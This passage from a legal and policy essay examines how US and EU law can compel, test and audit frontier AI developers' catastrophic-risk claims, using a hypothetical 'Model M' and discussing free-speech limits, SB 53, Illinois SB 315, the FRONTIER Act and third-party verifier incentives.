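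SB 261 failed completely. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority saw these as subjective, value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. It also thought that a state that wanted lower emissions could regulate them directly.

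Judge Bennett would also have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions figures. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that he did not think company-level data became commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. The ruling is preliminary, and either side could seek further review.

AI risk reports contain both kinds of statement. The number of blocked requests in Model M's tests is a record of past events involving the developer's own product, while the chance of a $1 billion attack next year is a prediction that depends on how strangers behave. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so a company could use the climate ruling to challenge that requirement. The state would reply that a developer assessing its own model is describing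 its product, which it knows far better than anyone else does.

That reply is good for test results but weaker for forecasts. Requiring a company to publish the safety framework it has already adopted also looks fairly secure, because the judges in both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez* distinguished existing policies or operations from opinions the state had prompted. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind judges in the rest of the country, but the circuit includes California, where most of the leading American developers are based.

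### Professional standards after *Chiles*

A state might try to avoid these problems by regulating a profession, for instance by licensing AI auditors and disciplining those who depart from accepted standards. The Supreme Court made this harder on 31 March 2026. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose work with clients consists only of talking, challenged the ban, and the state replied that it was regulating treatment.

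The justices ruled 8–1 for Chiles and sent the case back for the lower court to apply a stricter test, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (2026). They found that Colorado had discriminated against the views Chiles expressed in therapy. Justice Gorsuch rejected the argument that the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026).

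The Bloomberg Government commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what individual professionals say. In a passage quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that states might no longer be able to regulate treatments that consist of speech, even through malpractice suits.

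Suppose most security experts come to believe that no model like M can be safe, and a state suspends the licence of any auditor who tells a client otherwise. After *Chiles*, a suspended auditor would have a strong case against the state, because it would be punishing one side of a dispute. The state would have a stronger case if it punished the auditor for inventing test results or hiding a payment from the developer, because neither offence depends on which side is right about the risk.

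### When a disputed claim counts as opinion

Developers make many safety claims that no law requires. A false statement does not lose its constitutional protection merely by being false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Governments can still punish fraud and ban misleading advertising, but it is hard to decide whether a claim such as "very low risk" is false.

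In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), ONY sued for false advertising over a medical journal article reporting that premature babies given its lung treatment were about 50% more likely to die than those given a competitor's. The competitor had paid for the study, and ONY complained that the researchers had left out important data. The Second Circuit rejected the claim. It reasoned that scientific conclusions can in principle be proved or disproved, but that the First Amendment treats them much like opinions while scientists legitimately disagree about them. This protection depends on genuine data and an accurate description of the data and methods, so that other scientists can respond in print.

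Companies get less legal protection for claims in sales material. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), a jury found that a company had falsely told customers that a rival's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. The company cited *ONY*, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that an advertisement doesn't become immune because scientists are still debating its subject. Model M's developer could therefore expect strong protection for a technical paper that sets out its tests and their weaknesses, but much less for the words "very low risk" on a customer sign-up page.

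Opinions stated to investors fall under a separate rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued over payments it called kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, supports it with a false fact, or misleads a reasonable investor by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion. An executive who writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer risks misleading investors by omission.

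The same reasoning suits safety claims well, because it tests the basis for a belief that nobody can yet prove or disprove. If Model M's developer tells investors that it believes the risk is very low, they will assume that somebody competent looked into it. The statement could mislead them if the company had run no tests, or if its own security team had put the chance at 1 in 20 and the company had not disclosed that.

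### When advertisers need evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires companies to have evidence before they make a factual claim. An advertiser that presents something as scientifically proved needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the relevant field. For other factual claims, it needs a reasonable basis.

POM Wonderful's advertisements suggested that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had spent more than $35 million on research. One advertisement cited a small study in which the juice reduced arterial plaque by up to 30%, although a later, larger study of 289 people had found no such benefit overall. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed with the FTC that the company had misled people.

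The FTC had ordered POM to have at least two randomised trials behind any future claim about disease, but the judges reduced this to one. They held that, under *Central Hudson*, the agency had not justified a blanket rule that would keep a claim from the public even if a single large trial strongly supported it. They also noted that a company with weaker evidence can describe it honestly and clearly explain its limits.

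The FTC has applied the same principle to AI products. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

The FTC has required randomised trials for health claims about fruit juice, but it could not require them of Model M's developer, because no one can run a randomised trial of $1 billion cyberattacks. It could instead ask what security experts would regard as adequate support, but those experts disagree. The developer would be safest with a claim that matches its evidence, such as "outside testers got usable help with 10 of 1,000 requests". If it said only "very low risk", it could be asked what research supports that.

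### The good-faith exemption in SB 53

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

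A developer must satisfy both conditions. Executives who sincerely believe their claim but never tested Model M could fail the reasonableness condition, and executives who privately disbelieve their own impressive report would fail the good faith condition. The exemption would probably protect a claim like the one Anthropic made in February 2026 about automated research. METR found serious faults in the company's survey but agreed with the company's conclusion, which makes it hard to call the claim unreasonable, let alone false.

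The exemption may matter less than it seems, because the state must first prove that the statement was false or misleading. A catastrophe would not prove that a low risk estimate was false, since events with a 1 in 1,000 chance do sometimes happen. Prosecutors would have to concentrate on what the company knew and left out, which would be easiest to prove for statements about procedure.

SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. The Model M claim also covers attacks by criminals who use the model as a tool. If the developer lied about the risk of those attacks, which fall outside that definition, the attorney general might have to rely on ordinary consumer protection law.

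Without the exemption, developers would have good reason to publish nothing beyond the legal minimum, and the public would lose documents such as the risk reports that METR was able to criticise. Some critics will still find the exemption too generous, because a company can nearly always produce an expert who thought its claim reasonable. California could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep the evidence they had when they made a claim, so that a court can see what the expert relied on.

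### Whether licensing a model is a prior restraint

A state that cannot easily make developers talk about risk might instead require a licence before release. Opponents argue that a licence requirement is a prior restraint, an order that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

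The argument also depends on the premise that releasing software is publishing, and that premise has some support. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program online, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the judges never issued a new opinion.

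The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but distinguished what it communicates from what it does when it runs. The court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

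How a developer releases a model also matters. Posting weights for anyone to download resembles what Bernstein wanted to do. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers is providing a service, though its lawyers could still argue that the model's answers are speech and that users have a right to read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

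On balance, the objection is strong against requiring a licence to publish research papers, or making a licence depend on the opinions a model expresses, but weak against licensing a paid service according to whether its model can break into computer networks. In *Chiles*, the justices looked past Colorado's description of its law to see what it punished. Officials would therefore be more likely to lose in court if they refused Model M a licence because it explains hacking too clearly than if they refused because it had taken over a test network by itself.

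Legislators can also borrow safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI licensing law with fixed criteria and a deadline of, say, 60 days would be easier to defend than one that let an agency take a year to decide on an application.

### Two draft duties for Model M

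Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A duty written along those lines might read:

> Anyone who sells access to Model M in this state shall post on its website, before release and within 14 days of any change to the safeguards: the version tested and the test dates; who ran the tests and who paid for them; how many requests for help breaking into computer networks the testers sent; how many of those requests they marked as receiving usable help; and the marking rules they used. The seller may add any comment. A seller that tells customers the risk from Model M is low shall also state what probability it means, or that it has not estimated one.

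This would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit as the law stood in late 2026. Customers could use the figures to compare products, as Bernal thought they could with training data. The figures describe the seller's own product and past events, and the emissions figures passed for the same reason. The state does not supply a slogan, and the seller can explain why it thinks a bad score is misleading. The final sentence is the most open to challenge, because a probability is a judgement. But the seller can avoid it by not calling the risk low, and it works much like the rule in *Zauderer*, where the lawyer had to state the full terms of a promise he had chosen to make. New York's kosher law works the same way.

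The state should still prepare for intermediate scrutiny by gathering evidence that customers use such figures or that publishing them leads developers to improve their safeguards. California had studies of that kind for emissions.

The second draft asks for what many people most want to know, and would probably fail:

> Each year the developer of Model M shall publish its assessment of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophic cyberattack, including one that uses another company's model, and explain how this danger should change its business strategy. It shall display on its home page the words "This product is known to the State to endanger critical infrastructure."

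The assessment has the same faults as SB 261 because it requires predictions and an opinion on what the company should do about them. Because it includes other companies' models, it is also open to the objection made against reporting suppliers' emissions. The label, like the acrylamide warning, conveys a disputed conclusion in the state's words. Adding "some experts disagree" would probably not help, since California tried something similar with glyphosate, without success.

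If a court strikes down the second draft, the state can still estimate the risk itself and publish the result under its own name. It can also require the developer to run the tests and fix the problems found, which is the kind of direct regulation the *Sanchez* majority preferred to SB 261. Legislators should put the duty to test in a separate section from any duty to publish, and state that each remains in force if the other is struck down. In *Sanchez*, the district court must now decide whether California's valid emissions duties can remain in force without the invalid one.

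## Appointing the auditor: regulator, licensed verifier or hired firm

A duty to test Model M achieves little unless somebody competent checks the tests. A government can send its own staff, license private verifiers, or tell the developer to hire a firm. Recent laws and bills use all three arrangements, and the findings they require are very different. An auditor in Illinois will report whether a developer did what the law requires. Under a bill introduced in Congress, a verifier would also have to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

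The table shows where each measure stood in late 2026. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models.

| Measure | Status | Who checks | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside auditor required | Nothing, since the developer reports on itself |
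| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A state office, with help from a university centre | Whether developers' frameworks and reports meet the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | A firm the developer hires | Whether the developer substantially complied with the act's main section |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | IVOs, if a developer wants one | Whatever risks the client asks them to assess |
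| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, registry due by 2029 | Registered auditors | Whether a client has the controls that state law requires |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Whether the provider meets its duties, and whether the model poses a systemic risk |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the House in July 2026 | A hired firm and, for the largest developers, also a licensed IVO | Compliance from the firm, adequacy from the IVO |

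### California and New York: disclosure first

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law firm Cooley notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit of compliance.

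*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the idea behind SB 53, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification, and the report concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. If Model M's developer reports that its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 requests, SB 53 does not provide for an outsider to repeat the count.

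New York has moved closer to having a public examiner. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office, known as DIGIT, has opened a registration portal and that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

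The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which is public, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Officials will get technical advice from people the developers did not select, which is an advantage if the donors have no stake in the companies under review.

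### What an Illinois auditor must sign

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

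The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires what is mainly a compliance audit. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and reports, and explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

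But the same section also bans misleading risk statements, as SB 53 does, with the same good-faith exemption, so the auditor can't avoid the disputed science entirely. If a developer publishes a statement that a risk is "very low", the auditor needs some view on whether the statement is misleading, or at least on whether the exemption covers it. Auditors will probably treat this as a question of procedure and ask who reviewed the evidence before the company published. That check is useful but much narrower than confirming the claim.

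The audit might also miss the danger in the Model M claim. Illinois defines a catastrophic cyberattack as narrowly as California does, so an auditor could find full compliance without looking at criminals who use Model M as a tool.

The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The audit provisions give them no right to the full report, so the officials best placed to act on a bad finding may know little more than the public.

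### California's voluntary verifiers and registered auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require any AI company to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their expertise and set out the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

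A developer might hire an IVO to help its reputation or to prepare for a lawsuit. Under SB 813 as McNerney introduced it in 2025, certification would have given developers a defence against many injury claims. The final law makes an audit that followed a standard identified under it only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from an AI system.

Suppose a hospital sues Model M's developer after an attack. The developer can show the jury a favourable audit, and the hospital can show that the auditor never tried splitting an attack across several accounts. The jury then decides how much weight to give the audit. This is a better rule than giving audited developers immunity, because the value of an audit depends on what the auditor examined.

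SB 813 also disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system or model. California therefore does not vouch for the verifier's conclusion, much as New York's 2004 kosher law leaves rabbis to decide whether food is kosher. An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on the models it has assessed.

The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns auditors who check compliance with state law. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell such an audit without registering. Auditors may not review their own work, and may not assign to an audit anyone who was materially involved in its subject matter as an employee of the client during the previous 12 months. They must describe in their reports what they could not examine.

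An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped this. An auditor can therefore write a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

Registered auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement. The state must explain on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors don't have to say so in their advertisements, so some customers will mistake the number for a sign of approval.

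The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a committee that the field lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust. The final text partly allows for this lack by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Chamber was right about the state of the field in 2026. But accountants began auditing before their standards were complete, and the registry does not open for two years. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", though in Illinois, at least, it will be a year of preparation.

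### The European Commission as examiner

In the European Union, a public authority can examine the most capable models itself. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists.

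The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model.

This protects the examiner's independence fairly well, because a provider can neither choose a lenient examiner nor threaten to hire a different one. Expertise is still a problem, because the Commission has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers, usually on worse pay, and every expert it appoints has probably worked for or with at least one developer. The EU also uses private certifiers for some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, but its experience with certifiers of medical devices is less encouraging.

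### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

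In September OpenAI backed the bill's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If both chambers have not passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a firm each year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether its precautions are adequate. Suppose Model M's developer is "very large".

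A would-be IVO applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe and check fixes, how it will keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The bill defines that standard by weighing a model's benefits against its dangers. Expert panels may advise on the decision.

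This moves much of the scientific dispute to the licensing stage. If security experts disagree about whether a test detects dangerous hacking ability, the Under Secretary hears the argument once, before anyone applies the test to Model M. That is efficient and fairer to developers than arguing about the method after a bad result. But the finding is very demanding, because no current method can "ensure" that a model's risk is acceptable. An Under Secretary who read the word strictly would license nobody. Developers need not retain an IVO until a year after the first licence is given to an IVO with room for a client, so a strict or slow official could stall the scheme.

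The IVO may see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as its work reasonably requires. The developer may impose narrowly tailored confidentiality and security rules. If the developer withholds something that matters, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. The assessment also covers unreleased models that the developer uses internally.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot negotiate the final wording. A senior member of the IVO signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and complete. If the report on Model M lists faults, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within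 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a summary of the findings, along with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

A developer can write a plan in two weeks but can rarely carry it out in that time, so the opinion will often cover fixes the developer has only promised. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer made the fixes.

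If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to suspend the model.

The bill's duty to publish covers the regular reports but not the later opinion on the fixes or the supplementary report that withdraws a finding. The public could read in March that Model M's safeguards were adequate and never learn that the verifier withdrew that finding in April. A short amendment could require the developer to post a notice of any withdrawn finding, leaving out sensitive details.

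The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO misled the government in its plan, materially failed to follow the plan, lost its independence, or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if the models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's refusal to act caused the failure.

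This rule gives verifiers a reason to report problems, which most auditors lack. It also gives them a reason to list every conceivable fault, so that they can later point to whichever one turns out to matter. The requirement to recommend an adequate remedy should limit this padding, because a vague warning would not be enough for a verifier to keep its licence.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. This would probably end Illinois's audit requirement. AB 1405 is more likely to survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

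### Regulatory markets and insurance

The FRONTIER Act resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A private regulator can pay higher salaries than a ministry and can change its tests without waiting for a new law.

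Companies would prefer the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences. That works when results come in quickly, as they would with the accident rate of driverless cars, but it works badly for rare disasters. A careless verifier might be responsible for five models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack in a given year. If the risks are independent, the verifier has a 95% chance of getting through the year without an attack (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95), in which case its record will look as good as a careful competitor's.

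The government therefore has to judge verifiers on evidence that is available more often than catastrophes occur. It could plant known faults in a test system and see which verifiers find them, count near misses, or have a second team repeat a sample of assessments. All of these require officials who understand the work, so a state that licenses private verifiers needs fewer experts of its own but still needs some.

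Insurance is another way to give whoever assesses the risk a financial stake in being right. Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for combining strict liability for certain AI harms with compulsory insurance. An insurer that covers Model M loses money if it underestimates the danger, unlike a verifier, which has already collected its fee.

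A premium also implies a probability of loss, which the developer left out. An insurer that charges $5 million a year for full cover against a $1 billion loss presumably puts the yearly chance of that loss below 1 in 200, because otherwise it would expect to lose money. Quotes from several insurers would show how much informed people disagree when they have money at stake.

Insurance works least well for the most extreme harms, because an insurer cannot pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it and so has little reason to price that risk correctly. To address this, Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Insurers also lack data on AI attacks, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model helped. Compulsory cover would suit the $1 billion attack better than the loss of control that worries some researchers.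 It could operate alongside a verifier, whose reports the insurer would want to read.

### Peanuts, pollution and kosher certifiers

In March 2008 an auditor inspected a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated it "superior". Within a year, salmonella from the company's products had sickened more than 700 people, and nine died. Moss and Martin reported in the New York Times's *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (2009) that the auditor had less than a day to inspect the plant, was an expert in fresh produce, and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. The peanut company had paid for the audit, and customers such as Kellogg relied on it. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors some years earlier and decided not to buy.

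One case can't show that payment caused the failure, since an ignorant auditor who had only a day might have missed the problem whoever paid. An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%.

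The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the repeated measurements.

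Yet some certifiers do reliable work even though the companies they certify pay them. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, has studied two well-known examples, kosher certification agencies and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products.

Fraud was widespread in the American kosher meat trade in the early twentieth century, when butchers and slaughterhouses often paid their supervisors directly. In *Kosher* (2013), Lytton describes how large agencies changed this. The food company now pays the agency, and the agency pays the inspector. The agencies compete for the trust of observant customers, who read labels closely and complain loudly about mistakes. They also depend on one another, because ingredients certified by one agency end up in products certified by another. If an agency grows careless, its rivals soon complain. Lytton also credits the inspectors' religious commitment.

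Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, but insurers and building inspectors still relied on the results and had good reason to object to lenient testing.

In both cases, someone other than the paying client wanted an accurate answer and could often detect a wrong one. The peanut auditor worked for a client that wanted a certificate, and shoppers had never heard of him. AI verification currently looks more like the peanut case. Few users of Model M could tell a demanding audit from an easy one, and a hospital that never bought the model has no say. AI verifiers also have very few potential clients. If five companies need verifiers, a firm that offends one of them loses a fifth of the market. A large kosher agency has thousands of customers and can drop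 one with little loss of business.

Most of the American measures address payment only by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result. Illinois does this, as do SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's provisions on compliance audits. This removes the most direct financial incentive to report a favourable result, but the developer still chooses the auditor under all these measures, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

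A legislature could copy Gujarat easily enough. It could charge large developers a fee, as Illinois already does to cover its administrative costs, and use the money to pay auditors whom the regulator assigns at random. A term of three or four years would let the auditor learn how the company works, and a ban on renewal would remove the temptation to please the company. Random assignment could send a biology specialist to examine hacking tests, so the regulator should draw only from firms qualified to assess the particular danger. The Under Secretary could obtain the repeat measurements by using the power under the FRONTIER Act to order assessments that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

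Control over publication matters as much as payment. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions. The FRONTIER Act lets officials challenge a redaction to an IVO's report as too broad, and gives the Under Secretary 30 days to decide. The law could also let the auditor state publicly, in one sentence, whether the developer's summary fairly reflects the full report. This would reveal no secrets and would make it riskier for the developer to publish a misleading summary.

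### Limits on handing public power to private bodies

In the United States, relying on private verifiers may raise a constitutional objection, because the law limits how far government can delegate its power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours and wages for the rest. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

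The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, using financial projections from a private company that administers the fund. Challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. Justice Kagan reasoned for the majority that the company advises and calculates, while the FCC keeps the power to decide.

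The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe under this test. An IVO reports and recommends, but only the Secretary can suspend a model. A developer can be fined for failing to answer a report, but the bill does not expressly punish it for rejecting a recommendation. The risk lies in the regulations, which are to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. If they made every recommendation binding, a private firm would be giving orders to the developer, which would then have a serious argument that the arrangement fails the test. The Under Secretary can avoid this by hearing appeals and making the final decision.

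SB 813 raises less concern because nobody has to use an IVO. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which might remind a judge of the coal producers, but these groups only advise. Some other states, notably Texas, have stricter rules on delegation than the federal courts do.

### The breast implant case and verifiers' liability

A European case shows what can happen when a statute requires a certifier to check a manufacturer but doesn't specify how thoroughly. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. EU law required a private certifier to approve its quality system, and the company used TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but never examined the business records, which might have shown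 what silicone the company was buying.

French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The manufacturer became insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the company's records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court held that national law governs when a careless certifier must pay patients.

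EU medical device rules adopted in 2017 require unannounced inspections at least once every five years. An AI law could include this duty from the start, along with a duty to investigate any sign that a developer's records are wrong, such as a whistleblower's complaint or a test log with a missing week. Model M's verifier would then sometimes arrive without warning and test the version that customers use.

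The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers far more than European law does. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If Model M contributed to an attack that destroyed $1 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had lied in its report, though the government could still revoke the verifier's licence.

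Verifiers have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A verifier with a few dozen staff could not pay $1 billion, and firms might stay out of the business if one mistake could ruin them. Congress could cap a verifier's liability at, say, ten times its fee, and remove the cap for one that knowingly signed a false report or ignored clear warning signs. Honest verifiers could insure against the capped amount.

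## Examining the evidence: access, repeated tests and validity

An auditor has to gather evidence first-hand, a stage that accountants call fieldwork. For Model M, the auditor mainly needs to check the developer's report that its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 requests for help breaking into company networks. With the right records, an auditor can confirm that count within days. Finding out whether the tests resemble real attacks takes longer and requires much more access.

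### Fieldwork, step by step

The auditor first needs a secure way to see the evidence, because leaked model weights or security documents could cause harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that other industries already use, such as lending auditors monitored company devices or having them work on the developer's premises. Software can also let an auditor test a model without copying it, while hiding the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

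The auditor then traces the records. A developer usually runs many versions of a model, and a good result for the public version of Model M may not hold for a version with looser filters that selected partners use. The auditor therefore checks that the version in the test logs matches the one customers get, and traces a sample of reported results back to the raw transcripts. Tracing from the computer logs to the report is just as important, because only this reveals tests that the developer ran but left out.

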